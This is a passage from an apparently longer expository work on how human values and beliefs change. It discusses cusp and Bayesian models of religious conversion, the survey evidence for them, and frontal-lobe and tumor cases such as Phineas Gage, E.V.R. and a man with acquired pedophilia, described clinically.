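A jump can also be slow. Suppose an opinion changes at a rate of *I* + *Ax* − *x*³, with *A* = 3. When *I* is just above 2, the opinion barely moves at first. It takes roughly π/√(3*e*) units of time to get past the sticking point, where *e* is *I* − 2. That is about 9 units if *e* is 0.04 and 18 if it is 0.01. A churchgoer who crossed the threshold in March might therefore not leave until June, and what happened in church that day may have had nothing to do with his leaving.

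A change in attention can also cause a jump without any new information. Take someone at *A* = 3 and *I* = 1 who still belongs to the church, with an opinion of −1.53. If he has a busy year at work and his attention to the subject drops to 1.89, his valley disappears and his opinion moves to 1.59. If his attention then returns to 3, his opinion rises to 1.88 instead of returning to −1.53. The model therefore predicts that some people will leave a cause after a period of thinking about it less, and will find that they no longer agree with the cause when they return to the subject.

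Rising attention has a different effect on people with no opinion. If the arguments on both sides are equally strong, someone who starts at *x* = 0 when *A* is 0 will end up at 1.73 or −1.73 when *A* reaches 3, and a tiny influence in either direction determines which. A revival meeting or a political crisis could split a neutral crowd this way. Van der Maas adds that people who care a great deal but see equally good arguments on both sides may swing between extremes. Some of the Americans Schein studied after their release from Chinese prisons wavered between the two sides, although they may only have had mixed feelings.

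The basic model oddly implies that nobody can care strongly about an issue and remain a moderate. Van der Maas describes a variant that allows for committed moderates by letting a belief be neutral as well as positive or negative. In another variant, beliefs that agree with each other become more strongly linked, so an attitude that once needed attention to stay consistent can later stay consistent without it. If faith works this way, leaving a religion should become harder the longer a person has belonged to it.

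### Conversion as a decision

In *The Computations Underlying Religious Conversion*, the psychologist Francesco Rigoli (2023) explains sudden conversion by treating each faith as a hypothesis, rather than by ties that hold beliefs in place. A person weighs the hypotheses by her existing beliefs, new evidence, and utility, meaning what she stands to gain or lose by accepting or rejecting each one. Evidence can be her own experience or what other people tell her. She converts when the new faith outweighs the old one.

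The weighing of evidence follows Bayes' rule. Suppose a woman thinks the odds that a faith is true are 1 to 99. Then several of her prayers seem to be answered. She judges each of these events twice as likely if the faith is true as if it is false, so each one doubles the odds. After six they are 64 to 99, a probability of 39 percent. After the seventh they are 128 to 99, or 56 percent, and she converts, even though the seventh prayer counted for no more than the first.

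This assumes that wrongly rejecting the faith would be as bad as wrongly accepting it. If she is gravely ill and thinks it would be four times as bad, she will convert after the fifth prayer, when the probability is only 24 percent. Rigoli thinks people are unaware of this influence, so the faith would seem true to her rather than like a good bet.

Rigoli explains the apostle Paul's conversion by a single piece of evidence. Paul thought Christianity was false, but he presumably also thought that it must be true if Jesus, who was supposed to be dead, ever spoke to him. In this account, Paul changes quickly because something enormous happens to him, like the conscript under shelling, whereas the churchgoer in the cusp model changes because of a small event after a long build-up.

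Rigoli's model also implies that nobody can suddenly convert to a faith they know nothing about, since they must already have an idea of what would count as evidence for it. Ratisbonne's conversion is consistent with this prediction, since he already knew enough about Catholicism to understand what a vision of the Virgin Mary would mean. Few conversions can test the prediction, however, because most converts have lived among believers and already know something about the faith.

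Rigoli also makes a riskier prediction, that a conversion that depends mainly on books, television and other media should always be slow, because each piece of evidence is undramatic. If teenagers radicalize online within weeks, as some recent reports say, that would be hard to explain with a similar model, unless the change comes from the people they meet online.

The two models differ most clearly in their predictions about what happens after a conversion. If the woman's next prayer fails and this halves the odds, she is back at 39 percent, and in the simplest version of Rigoli's model she gives up the faith again. In the cusp model, a single setback would hardly affect her. New converts who repeatedly leave and rejoin a faith would therefore fit the simple Bayesian model better, while those who stay despite setbacks would fit the cusp model better. But Rigoli counts friendships as part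 of utility, so in his model a woman with new friends in the church could also stay after a setback. Studying people who convert alone would be more informative.

Snoke's account of conversion, in which tension builds up between world views, is closer to the cusp in this respect. Any theory of this kind has to explain why people don't release the tension little by little as it grows. In the network models, they don't because giving up one belief at a time makes a person's beliefs less consistent for a while.

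In Rigoli's account, a convert can change her mind about what is true without changing what she values. She may be pursuing the same health or safety as before, like the accountant who expected God to repay his gifts. The network models can more easily represent a change of values, because a value can be one of the nodes. But they give values no more resistance to change than any other belief, which is hard to reconcile with how slowly values drift in most adults.

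### What the surveys confirm

The cusp model predicts that people who don't care much about an issue will cluster around the middle, while people who care will split into two camps. A survey about military demobilization, published by Stouffer and colleagues in 1949, shows this pattern. Respondents rated their attitude from 0 to 6 and the strength of their feeling from 0 to 5. When van der Maas and two colleagues reanalyzed the answers, they found that attitude ratings had one peak among people with weak feelings and two among people with strong feelings. But the survey can't show that anyone jumped from one camp to the other. Holding an extreme view could also cause people to feel strongly about it, rather than the reverse.

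The prediction has since had a much larger test, with mixed results. *Involvement as a Polarizing Factor* (Hoffstadt et al., 2025) used five representative surveys from 79 countries to study attitudes toward COVID-19 vaccines, attitudes toward the European Union and general political orientation. More involved people tended to hold more extreme attitudes. The model's other predictions held for vaccine attitudes, but for the EU and political orientation, involvement either had no effect or produced patterns that contradicted the model.

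The model did worse on political orientation than on opinions about one vaccine. This is discouraging for applying it to values, because political orientation covers many issues and is closer to a value. The variant with committed moderates might fit the political data better, but a theory that can accommodate both a split into two camps and a large group in the middle is harder to prove wrong.

Unlike either of these tests, *Using a cognitive network model of moral and social beliefs* (Dalege and van der Does, 2022) followed people as they changed. It surveyed a nationally representative sample of 979 Americans about genetically modified food and childhood vaccines four times over about 30 days. The questions covered moral beliefs, such as whether the technology benefits children, and social beliefs, such as how many doctors think it is safe. Between the second and third surveys, most participants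 read a message about safety that quoted reports from the National Academies of Sciences.

To measure a person's dissonance, Dalege and van der Does added up each belief's distance from every other belief, weighted by the strength of the tie between them. If a mother scores 0.8 on trusting scientists and −0.6 on thinking that vaccines work, on a scale from −1 to 1, the distance is 1.4. The pair adds 0.56 to her dissonance if the tie is 0.4, but only 0.14 if it is 0.1. Dalege and van der Does estimated the ties from the whole sample and assumed that each person's own ties were similar.

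People with more dissonance were more likely to change their beliefs later, and tended to do so in ways that reduced it. Measures of dissonance that took the ties into account also worked better than traditional ones, which count only the raw disagreements. This supports the basic assumption that inconsistency drives change, but random error could produce some of the same pattern. Someone who ticks the wrong box on one question will look inconsistent in that survey, and will seem to have resolved the inconsistency when they tick the right one in the next.

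The idea that attention pushes a person's beliefs toward agreement with each other reconciles these findings with the cusp model, in which attention makes people harder to persuade. Attention stabilizes beliefs that already agree, but it makes conflicts between beliefs harder to ignore, so one of them is more likely to change.

Dalege, Galesic and Olsson (2024) built a broader theory on this idea in *Networks of Beliefs*. They distinguish conflicts among a person's own beliefs, conflicts between those beliefs and what the person thinks others believe, and mismatches between what the person thinks others believe and what those others actually believe. A conflict leads to change only if the person feels it, which depends on attention. For example, a recruit may hold views that her friends would hate but feel no pressure while she is thinking about the cause and not about her friends. Two surveys,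 of 973 and 669 people, supported the theory's assumptions and its predictions that attention to one part of the network makes that part more consistent.

These studies measured small changes in attitudes toward single issues, mostly among people who would have described themselves the same way before and after. None observed a conversion. Even a large change in attitude does not necessarily involve a change in values. A father who turns against a vaccine, or in favor of it, may want his children to be safe as much as he did before.

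The best evidence for real jumps and hysteresis in people comes from other areas of psychology. In an experiment that van der Maas describes, two lights flash at opposite corners of a rectangle, then two more flash at the remaining corners, and viewers see the lights move either up and down or from side to side. As the researchers gradually changed the rectangle's proportions, viewers kept seeing the same motion for longer than the shape justified, whichever way the proportions were changing. The researchers ruled out slow responses as the cause by having viewers answer only after each trial ended.

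The Santa Fe Institute book also describes a patient who gradually stopped taking antidepressants without knowing when the dose was falling. The patient's weekly symptom scores jumped at 18 weeks. This is a rare case in which researchers recorded both a slow change in a possible cause and a sudden change in a person. But it concerns one patient's mood, and a statistical test that finds a jump can't show whether the halfway point was unstable. (Whether measurements of this kind could give early warning of a change in values is a separate question.)

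Critics have long suspected that such models can be made to fit anything. In 1977 Zahler and Sussmann attacked the use of the cusp in the social sciences, partly because they thought it made no testable predictions. Van der Maas replies that researchers can now test for two camps, unstable middle positions and hysteresis. This is a fair answer for experiments with flashing lights, where the experimenter controls the cause. But nobody can gradually strengthen and weaken the case for Christianity in the same way, and no one knows how to measure how much a sermon changes *I*. Van der Maas himself writes that the evidence for sudden jumps in people's central attitudes is mostly anecdotal, and that such jumps are very hard to capture in a series of measurements.

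Few people convert in any given year, so researchers would have to survey many people often to catch a conversion. Surveying the non-Christians in the Hong Kong and Macau study every week for three years would have taken about 71,000 questionnaires. The questions might also have affected the result. *Unfreezing attitudes*, a proposal for an experiment, points out that if attention makes opinions harder to change, then asking people about an opinion could "freeze" it. For example, people who are asked about their faith every week may be less likely to lose it.

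## Damage to the frontal lobes: Phineas Gage and modern patients

Brain injuries offer a better chance than conversions of linking a change in a person to a sudden cause. Doctors can often date an injury to the minute and see on a scan which tissue it destroyed, whereas nobody can measure how much one sermon contributed to a churchgoer's decision to leave. The best-known cases involve the frontal lobes, behind the forehead, and especially their lower middle part, the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, which helps people attach emotional value to options.

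Some people with damage there lose their jobs, marriages and savings although they still do well on intelligence tests. They may have stopped caring about these things, or they may care as much as before and be unable to act on it. (Damage that brings a new and specific desire is a separate matter.)

### Two reports on Phineas Gage

On September 13, 1848, a 25-year-old railroad foreman named Phineas Gage was packing gunpowder into a hole in the rock near Cavendish, Vermont, with a tamping iron, a pointed rod more than a meter long and about three centimeters thick. The powder exploded and drove the iron in under his left cheekbone and out through the top of his head. Gage spoke within a few minutes and walked up a flight of stairs to his bed. Infection then nearly killed him, and his friends had a coffin ready when John Harlow, a young local doctor, drained an abscess.

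Harlow's first report, *Passage of an Iron Rod through the Head* (November 1848), mostly described the wound. Harlow noted that Gage was childish and would not take $1,000 for a few pebbles, and promised to describe his mental state later. He did so in *Recovery from the Passage of an Iron Bar through the Head* (1868), after Gage's death. Gage's employers had thought him their most capable foreman before the injury but would not take him back, and his friends said he was "no longer Gage". He swore, showed little respect for other people, resisted any advice that conflicted with his desires, and kept dropping his plans for new ones.

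The psychologist Malcolm Macmillan, who has spent years checking later writers' accounts of Gage's case, points out in *Phineas Gage* (2008) that almost everything known about the change in Gage comes from Harlow's summary, which is under 200 words long, and a few remarks from 1848. The summary also seems to describe Gage in April 1849, only seven months after the accident.

Henry Bigelow, a Harvard surgeon who had Gage under his care in Boston for several weeks, disagreed with Harlow. He reported in *Case of Recovery from the Passage of an Iron Bar* (1850) that Gage had recovered in body and mind. The neurosurgeon Fred Barker, in *Phineas among the phrenologists* (1995), traces the disagreement to the two doctors' training. Harlow had studied under a professor who was respectful of phrenology, the theory that each part of the brain's surface controlled one aspect of character. Bigelow had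 been taught that damage to the cerebral hemispheres had no effect on the intellect.

For two decades most doctors accepted Bigelow's account. *Case studies of focal prefrontal lesions in Man* (Loring and Meador, 2006) cites Barker's count of 14 mentions of Gage in American medical journals before 1868. Eleven relied on Bigelow, and none described a change in behavior.

Modern writers have often exaggerated the damage to Gage's character. In *Neuroscience Education Begins With Good Science*, Schleim (2022) assessed 25 journal articles about him. Thirteen described him as having traits resembling psychopathy, such as frequent lying or violence, while only four mentioned his recovery. Only one considered an explanation for his behavior other than the brain injury, such as how people reacted to his disfigured face. Schleim adds that the accident may have traumatized Gage and that his employers'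 refusal to take him back may have provoked some of his insults.

Even if Harlow's description of Gage is accurate, it contains little evidence about Gage's values. The swearing and impatience suggest disinhibition, and the abandoned plans suggest a loss of persistence, which is a trait rather than a value. Gage's mother told Harlow that her son had become very fond of children, horses and dogs, which is the closest thing to a new value.

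### The coach driver in Chile

Gage later worked in a New Hampshire livery stable for about 18 months, then moved to Chile and drove stagecoaches. Harlow dates the move to 1852, but a note apparently in Gage's hand suggests that he was still in the United States in August 1854. He left Chile in 1859 and died in California in May 1860, after a series of epileptic seizures. (Harlow gives the year as 1861, but funeral records show that he was wrong.)

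Macmillan and his colleague Matthew Lena think Gage largely recovered. The University of Akron's *Psychosocial Adaptation* sets out their evidence. An 1860 advertisement for the coach from Valparaíso to Santiago, the route Gage is thought to have driven, describes a 13-hour journey of 110 miles that started at four in the morning. A driver would have had to look after the horses, load luggage, collect fares and deal with passengers, and Gage did not know the local language when he arrived. Henry Trevitt, a doctor who lived in Valparaíso in 1858 and 1859, said he knew Gage well and saw no impairment of his mental faculties.

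They think the job itself helped, because it gave him a fixed sequence of tasks every working day. They compare him with a woman whom Thomsen and colleagues described in 1990. She had suffered severe damage to both frontal lobes at 17 and behaved without inhibition for ten years. Then she moved in with a man who wrote out a list of tasks for her to do in the same order every day. After two years she could look after herself, shop and do housework, though she was still childish and had a mild temper.

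The evidence for Gage's recovery is thin too. Trevitt had not known him before the accident, and by "mental faculties" he may have meant intelligence rather than character. The advertisement shows what the job involved but not how well Gage did it. Still, a man who offended everyone and dropped every plan is unlikely to have lasted for years as a coach driver. Gage began moving from one employer to another only after his seizures started. If a daily routine was enough to restore his conduct, the injury had probably damaged his self-control more than his values.

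### Where the iron went

The neurologists Hanna and Antonio Damasio saw Gage as an early example of a lasting condition they knew from their own patients, who had normal intelligence but made disastrous decisions. Macmillan objects that they fitted their description of Gage's injury and behavior to these patients. The comparison depends partly on which brain tissue Gage lost, but nobody examined his brain after he died, and Harlow obtained only the skull.

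Rick and Ken Tyler studied two-dimensional scans of Gage's skull in 1982. In 1994, Hanna Damasio and colleagues measured the skull, stretched a computer model of another person's skull to fit, and placed a brain of about the right size inside. In 2004, Peter Ratiu and Ion-Florin Talos made a detailed scan of Gage's own skull. They noticed that the hole in its base was narrower than the iron, so the skull must have hinged open to let the iron through. In 2012, Van Horn, Irimia and colleagues combined that scan with brain images from 110 healthy men to estimate which connections the iron cut (*Mapping Connectivity Damage in the Case of Phineas Gage*).

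| Reconstruction | Left frontal lobe | Right frontal lobe |
|---|---|---|
| Harlow, 1868 | Destroyed | Spared |
| Tyler and Tyler, 1982 | Most of the damage | Some damage |
| Damasio and colleagues, 1994 | Damaged | Damaged, though less on the underside |
| Ratiu and Talos, 2004 | Damaged | Spared |
| Van Horn and colleagues, 2012 | Damaged | No direct damage |

Van Horn and colleagues estimate that the iron destroyed about 4 percent of the cortex's gray matter and 11 percent of the white matter, the fibers that connect brain regions. Both reconstructions based on the detailed scan show the iron staying on the left side. Many of the modern patients have damage on both sides, so Gage may be a poor model for them. But bleeding and infection probably destroyed tissue beyond the iron's path, and a skull scan can't show how much.

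### The accountant E.V.R.

Doctors could examine later patients much more thoroughly. Paul Eslinger and Antonio Damasio described one, known as E.V.R., in 1985. E.V.R. was a successful 35-year-old accountant when surgeons removed a large tumor that had been pressing on both frontal lobes. The operation damaged both sides of his brain, including the ventromedial prefrontal cortex.

E.V.R. went back to work after three months. He soon quit to start a building business with a man his firm had fired, and lost all his savings. Other employers dismissed him for lateness and disorganization. His wife left him, he remarried and divorced again, and he moved in with his parents. Some days he did nothing but shave and wash his hair. He couldn't buy a small item without comparing brands and prices at length, and he refused to throw away five broken television sets.

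Ordinary tests showed nothing wrong. His verbal IQ was 120 and his memory score was 140 (100 is average for both). According to one evaluation, his problems were emotional, not neurological, and psychotherapy could help.

Eslinger and Damasio called E.V.R.'s condition "acquired sociopathy", but the name fits him badly. His manners and temper remained appropriate, and his decisions mainly harmed himself. Loring and Meador use the term only for people injured in early childhood who steal and attack others. E.V.R. still seems to have wanted a business, a wife and money, and his next plan was to drive wealthy vacationers around the country in a motor home.

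It is also unclear how quickly he changed. In *Human lesion studies of ventromedial prefrontal cortex*, Schneider and Koenigs (2017) date his difficulties to after the operation. But according to Loring and Meador, doctors looked for the tumor because his personality had already changed. Tumors like his destroy tissue slowly, so he may have been changing for years before the operation.

Damasio explained such patients with the somatic marker hypothesis. According to this hypothesis, when a healthy person thinks of a risky choice, the thought sets off a faint version of the emotion that a bad outcome would cause, and this bodily signal steers them away. The ventromedial prefrontal cortex links the thought to the emotion, so a person with damage there can still describe the risk but no longer gets the signal to avoid it.

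Researchers tested this idea with a card game in which players draw from four decks. Over the long run, players win money from two of the decks and lose money from the other two. Keeping an exact tally is too difficult, so players rely on a sense of which decks are bad. Healthy players gradually move to the good decks, and they start to sweat slightly before drawing from a bad one. Patients with ventromedial damage keep drawing from the bad decks and don't sweat beforehand.

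This result supports the hypothesis but has other possible explanations. Damage elsewhere in the prefrontal cortex can also make people play badly. Patients with ventromedial damage are slow to abandon a choice that is no longer rewarded, which would hurt them in a game like this. Whatever the mechanism, playing badly doesn't mean a person no longer wants money.

### What relatives notice

Studies of groups can show whether E.V.R. was exceptional. Researchers often use the Iowa Scales of Personality Change, on which someone who knows the patient well rates 30 characteristics from 1 to 7, as they were before the damage and as they are now. *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making* (McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2016) describes the procedure.

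In studies by Barrash and colleagues, patients with ventromedial damage on both sides typically had blunted emotions, a short temper and poor judgment. They behaved inappropriately, had trouble pursuing goals and lacked insight into their condition. Because patients lack this insight, a relative's account is usually more reliable than the patient's. But relatives rate the earlier years from memory and know about the damage. A woman whose husband has just lost their savings may remember him as more careful than he was.

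These changes are also weak evidence of a change in values. A father who forgets his daughter's birthday and shouts at her when she mentions it will get bad ratings for planning and irritability, but the ratings can't show whether she matters less to him.

Frontal damage doesn't change everyone's personality. *Forensic psychiatric analysis of organic personality disorders after craniocerebral injury in Shanghai* covered 1,027 people assessed forensically after head injuries. Doctors diagnosed a personality disorder in 52.7 percent of those with damage to the frontal or temporal lobes and in 11.0 percent of the rest. They were probably not typical of people with head injuries, and the doctors may have expected to find personality disorders after frontal damage. Even so, nearly half of those with frontal or temporal damage were not diagnosed with one.

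The kind of change an injury will cause is even harder to predict. *Personality change after traumatic brain injury*, a review and meta-analysis, found poor evidence linking damage in particular parts of the brain to particular changes. In the case studies it covered, all five impulsive patients and all five apathetic patients had frontal damage.

### Moral judgment

In 2007 Koenigs and colleagues gave moral dilemmas to six patients with ventromedial prefrontal damage on both sides, twelve patients with brain damage elsewhere and twelve healthy people. In one such dilemma, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless you push a large man off a footbridge into its path. Most people say they would not push him. The six patients with ventromedial damage were more willing than the others to accept harming one person to save several.

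Other researchers have since found the same pattern, and Schneider and Koenigs report that patients also sweat less than other people when they approve of such harm. But according to *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex*, these patients usually judge moral questions, such as whether to cheat on taxes, normally unless the dilemma involves seriously injuring someone with their own hands. In Koenigs's study, they also rejected purely selfish violence, as everyone else did.

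The patients may therefore value human life as much as before. Most people feel both that five deaths are worse than one and that pushing a man to his death is horrible. If the damage weakens the horror, the patients judge by the number of deaths. Whether this is a change of values depends on whether the horror counts as part of a value or only as a feeling that helps people act on it.

Damage to the hippocampus, a structure best known for its role in memory, can shift moral judgment in the opposite direction. McCormick and colleagues gave similar dilemmas to patients with this damage. The patients approved of harming one person to save several less often than healthy people did, and were more emotionally aroused during the task. Their answers may depend on how they imagine the scene rather than on valuing life more.

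Patients' answers to dilemmas are also a poor guide to their behavior. *The role of social cognition in decision making* points to an apparent contradiction in the ultimatum game, where one player proposes how to split some money and both get nothing if the other refuses. Patients with ventromedial damage are more likely than other people to refuse unfair offers, but weaker emotions alone should make them accept more often. The results may differ from those for trolley problems because the game involved real money, while the trolley problems were hypothetical.

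### Lost values or lost control

E.V.R. could still say what was right. Examiners told him about a psychiatrist who refused to treat a patient after learning that the patient had been forced to eat human flesh to survive. E.V.R. answered that a psychiatrist's duty is to treat a patient's illness, not to judge whether the patient deserves treatment. Eslinger and Damasio thought E.V.R. had kept the social knowledge he acquired before the damage, but that situations in his own life no longer brought it to mind.

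An experiment by Beer and colleagues in 2003 suggests the same gap. Patients with ventromedial damage talked to a stranger who was secretly working with the researchers, and some revealed things that most people would keep private, such as "I felt guilty when I cheated on my wife". That remark breaks a rule about what to tell strangers, but someone who says it evidently still knows that cheating is wrong.

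Impatience could have caused much of E.V.R.'s behavior without any change in his values. Psychologists often describe the present worth of a delayed reward as *A*/(1 + *kD*), where *A* is the reward, *D* the delay and *k* the person's impatience. Suppose someone can have 40 euros today or 100 euros in 60 days. If his *k* is 0.01 per day, the delayed 100 euros are worth 62.50 euros to him now, so he waits. If brain damage raises his *k* to 0.05, they are worth only 25 euros, so he takes the 40, even though he wants money as much as before. Sellitto and colleagues found in 2010 that patients with ventromedial damage discount delayed rewards more steeply than other people.

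But a person can know a rule without valuing what it protects. A man who left the Catholic Church 30 years ago may still be able to explain why missing Mass is a sin. A value also has to motivate the person who holds it. If brain damage leaves someone's understanding of a concept such as fairness intact but stops it from motivating them, the value is at least weaker, even if their answers on a values survey stay the same.

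Games with real money give some support to this view. Krajbich and colleagues found in 2009 that patients with ventromedial damage shared less with anonymous partners and were less likely to repay partners who had trusted them. The patients lost nothing by keeping the money, so bad planning can't easily explain their choice. This is probably the best evidence that such damage weakens concern for other people, though sharing with an anonymous stranger is very different from caring for a friend.

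Another possibility is that the damage makes preferences unstable. Someone who prefers apples to pears and pears to plums should also prefer apples to plums. Patients with ventromedial damage break this rule more often than other people when choosing between foods, colors or famous people. A patient may therefore no longer have a single ranking, old or new, to act on.

One way to tell lost control from lost values would be to offer patients help that limits their later choices. Suppose E.V.R.'s brother had offered to hold his savings and release them only for rent and food. If E.V.R. still valued security but knew he couldn't protect it, he would have had reason to agree, much as Parfit's young Russian signed away his land in advance. He would have had no such reason if he no longer cared about security. However, a refusal would be hard to interpret, because a patient who lacks insight may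 see no need for help.

### Damage before values form

If the adult patients rely on what they learned before their injuries, people injured as infants should be worse off. Loring and Meador describe two such people. The first, a 20-year-old woman, had been run over by a vehicle at 15 months. She seemed to recover within days, but from the age of three she did not respond normally to punishment. As a teenager she stole from her family and from stores and attacked people. At 18 she had a baby and showed no sensitivity to the child's needs. The second, a 23-year-old man, had lost part of his right frontal lobe to tumor surgery at three months. He stole, lied and sometimes assaulted people, and he neglected the child he fathered.

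Unlike E.V.R., neither of them could say how to handle a social problem when examiners asked. The difference in moral judgment is larger. Schneider and Koenigs report that people injured in early childhood have endorsed violence for their own benefit, which is more than people injured as adults accept.

This contrast suggests that the ventromedial region is needed more for acquiring moral values than for remembering them. It fits Byrnes's view that people learn their values during life, but a theory in which values mature from an inborn plan could also explain it. Such early injuries are rare, and the two patients had damage in different places. They had also been impulsive and shown poor judgment throughout childhood, which may have deprived them of friendships and schooling that teach other children to care about people.

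### Patients who improved

Frontal surgery made one man, K.M., kinder. He fractured his skull at 16 and developed severe epilepsy. He became violent and stubborn and seemed to enjoy frightening his neighbors. When he was 27, the neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield removed about a third of the mass of both frontal lobes to stop the seizures. K.M. became pleasant and considerate, and his IQ score rose from 83 to 94, perhaps partly because he took a different version of the test. Six years later he was one of the more popular people in his village, and his relatives said he was his old self. He also served in the army until a seizure ended his service.

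K.M. behaved badly for 11 years, but his earlier character returned after surgeons removed a good deal of his brain tissue. They concluded that diseased tissue can do more harm than missing tissue because it disrupts the healthy parts around it. If so, he probably never lost his consideration for others, even if someone who met him at 25 might have thought he had.

In *Neural correlates of improvements in personality and behavior following a neurological event*, King and colleagues (2020) studied 97 patients, some of whom became easier to live with after a stroke or the removal of a tumor than they had been before. Most of the patients had a relative or friend who could make that comparison. The improvements were most consistently linked to damage at the very front of both frontal lobes and in part of the right one. Those who improved had tended to behave worse beforehand.

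That tendency may come from errors of memory. If a sister remembers her brother's earlier years too harshly, he will seem to have improved when he hasn't changed. But the researchers suggest that damage may also dampen extreme emotions, which would help an unusually angry man more than a calm one. Schneider and Koenigs describe a related benefit in Vietnam veterans with penetrating head injuries. Those with ventromedial damage had lower rates of depression and post-traumatic stress disorder than other veterans. A man who shouts less because he feels less anger may still care about the same things.

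### Religious fundamentalism and political authority

Asp and colleagues (2012) studied whether ventromedial damage affects religious and political beliefs. They compared ten patients with this damage, ten with damage elsewhere in the brain, and 16 people who had survived a life-threatening illness that spared the brain. The ventromedial group scored highest on questionnaires about religious fundamentalism and obedience to authority. The comparison with survivors of other illnesses was useful because danger alone can make people value security and order more. Asp and colleagues proposed that people need the ventromedial region to doubt what they hear.

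Ferguson and colleagues (2024), in *A neural network for religious fundamentalism derived from patients with brain lesions*, studied larger groups of 106 American veterans of the Vietnam War and 84 patients from Iowa. They used lesion network mapping, which tests whether damage in different places falls on the same circuit. For each patient, they used scans of healthy people to find which other regions the damaged area normally works with. They then looked for connections more common among patients with high fundamentalism scores.

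The network was mostly in the right hemisphere and included the orbitofrontal cortex above the eye, which overlaps the ventromedial region. The maps from the two groups were very similar, with a correlation of 0.82. The network also resembled the networks for lesions that lead to criminal behavior or to confabulation, in which people produce false memories without meaning to deceive.

The 0.82 measures how well the two maps agree, not how accurately a scan could predict a patient's religious views. The researchers also did not know how fundamentalist each person was before the injury, so they could not identify anyone who had changed. A veteran with a high score may have held the same beliefs since growing up in a strict church.

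Comparing different injuries still gives some evidence of an effect, because a soldier's religion is unlikely to affect where shrapnel hits his head. But damage can change a questionnaire score without changing faith, for example if it makes people think more rigidly or agree more readily with strongly worded statements. And someone who becomes more certain that scripture contains no errors has changed a factual belief, which may not change how much he cares about tradition or unbelievers.

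Planned surgery allows a better test because researchers can question patients beforehand. Urgesi and colleagues (2010) assessed 88 people with brain tumors before and after surgery. They measured self-transcendence, which in personality psychology means a tendency to feel part of something larger than oneself. (Schwartz uses the same word for a group of values.) It rose soon after surgery in patients with damage to parts of the parietal lobes, toward the back of the brain. The study shows that brain damage can quickly change a person's spiritual outlook, but feeling at one with the universe does not necessarily make someone more generous.

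### Frontotemporal dementia

Frontotemporal dementia damages the frontal and temporal lobes over years. Some people with it lose empathy and tact while their memory is still fairly good. Strohminger and Nichols (2015), in *Neurodegeneration and Identity*, asked 248 relatives of patients how much the patient still seemed like the same person. The patients had frontotemporal dementia, Alzheimer's disease, or amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, which mainly affects movement.

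Relatives were most likely to feel they had lost the person they knew when the patient's moral character had changed. Memory loss had no measurable effect once the researchers took other changes into account. Patients with frontotemporal dementia therefore seemed the most changed, although people with Alzheimer's disease usually forget far more.

This helps to explain why Gage's friends said he was "no longer Gage" even though he remembered them. But the relatives judged both the patient's character and whether he still seemed like the same person, so a wife whose husband has been cruel to her may rate him low on both. They could also see only his behavior. A man who stops comforting his wife when she cries may no longer care, or he may no longer recognize that she is upset.

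Frontotemporal dementia also changes a person more gradually than Gage's injury did. Gage's employers could compare the foreman they had known in September with the man who asked for his job back in April. A woman whose husband has the disease sees him every day and may blame stress or a failing marriage for a long time. If he then laughs at her mother's funeral, she may date the change to that day, even though it began earlier.

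## New desires from tumors, epilepsy, drugs and brain stimulation

Damage to the frontal lobes usually weakens traits a person already had, such as patience, tact or concern for others. More rarely, a brain disease or its treatment seems to add a desire. People have started gambling after taking a drug for stiff muscles, become religious after a seizure, and come to love a singer's music while an electrode was stimulating their brain. In some of these cases, doctors could remove the suspected cause and see whether the desire disappeared.

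### A tumor that grew back

In 2003, the neurologists Jeffrey Burns and Russell Swerdlow described a 40-year-old schoolteacher in Virginia. According to CBS News' *Tumor Goes, So Does Bad Behavior*, he began collecting pornography in 2000, much of it showing children and adolescents. He recalled no abnormal sexual urges for most of his life before then. When he made advances to his young stepdaughter, his wife called the police, and a court convicted him of child molestation. He then failed a treatment program because he kept asking people for sex.

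The day before his sentencing, he went to a hospital with a headache. According to *From Neuroscience to Law*, he also had poor balance and was unconcerned when he wet himself. A scan showed a tumor displacing the right orbitofrontal cortex. After surgeons removed it, his behavior improved, he completed a second program, and he moved back in with his family. About a year later, the headaches returned and he secretly began collecting pornography again. The tumor had partly regrown. After another operation, the urges subsided.

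The first recovery is weak evidence that the tumor was responsible. By then the man had nearly gone to prison and was attending a program for sexual addiction, and either could have changed his behavior. The relapse is better evidence because he started collecting pornography again before a scan showed that the tumor had regrown, so he wasn't simply acting as he thought a man with a tumor would.

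But the same sequence would occur if the tumor had only weakened his control over an interest he already had. Burns told CBS News that this was possible and that nobody knew whether it was the case. *The Neurobiology and Psychology of Pedophilia* (Tenbergen, Wittfoth and colleagues, 2015) also suggests that the tumor may have released an underlying orientation. Removing a tumor can show that the tumor was sustaining a behavior without showing where the desire came from.

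The man also seems to have kept some of his values. Swerdlow said the man knew his behavior was wrong. The man told his doctors that "the pleasure principle overrode" everything else, and he hid his collection when the tumor regrew. If he had come to think such behavior acceptable, he would have had less reason to hide it from his wife, though he might still have feared the police.

### A new interest or a missing brake

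Researchers call such cases acquired pedophilia to distinguish them from developmental pedophilia, which usually appears by early adulthood and has no known neurological cause. The term can be misleading because it often refers to behavior rather than a lasting sexual preference. Tenbergen and colleagues estimate that only about half of the people who sexually abuse children are sexually attracted to them.

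*The Neuroanatomical Bases of Pedophilia* (Joyal, 2023) reviewed 64 acquired cases from 29 publications. The average age at onset was about 53, and all but one of the patients were men. Most had also behaved impulsively in other ways, such as propositioning adults, stealing or overeating. Joyal concludes that the damage caused a general loss of restraint or an increase in sexual drive rather than a new interest in children.

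Joyal's evidence is uneven. Twenty-four of the 64 cases come from a single 1947 report on people who had survived a form of encephalitis. Some of the other reports, including his entry for the Virginia schoolteacher, contain no information about impulsive behavior outside sex. The theory of general impulsivity also poorly fits a 59-year-old man with Parkinson's disease, whose attention and planning were excellent and whose impulsiveness seemed to be confined to sex. Joyal interprets his case as one of raised sexual drive.

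The case reports recorded whether there had been an earlier sexual interest in children for only 26 of the patients, and five of them (19 percent) had one. With so few patients, the true share could easily be anywhere from 8 to 38 percent. It could be higher still if some patients hid a longstanding interest because they faced criminal charges, or if the interest was too weak for them to notice while their brains were healthy.

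Joyal admits that the near absence of women among these cases is a puzzle for his view. If the damage only removes restraint, women with similar damage should behave in similar ways. He suggests that hormones or other biological differences in sex drive may explain why so few do. Another possibility is that more men than women already have a weak sexual interest in children, which they stop restraining after the damage. Joyal proposes asking patients about their sexual fantasies, which few case reports mention, to find out whether they have a new preference.

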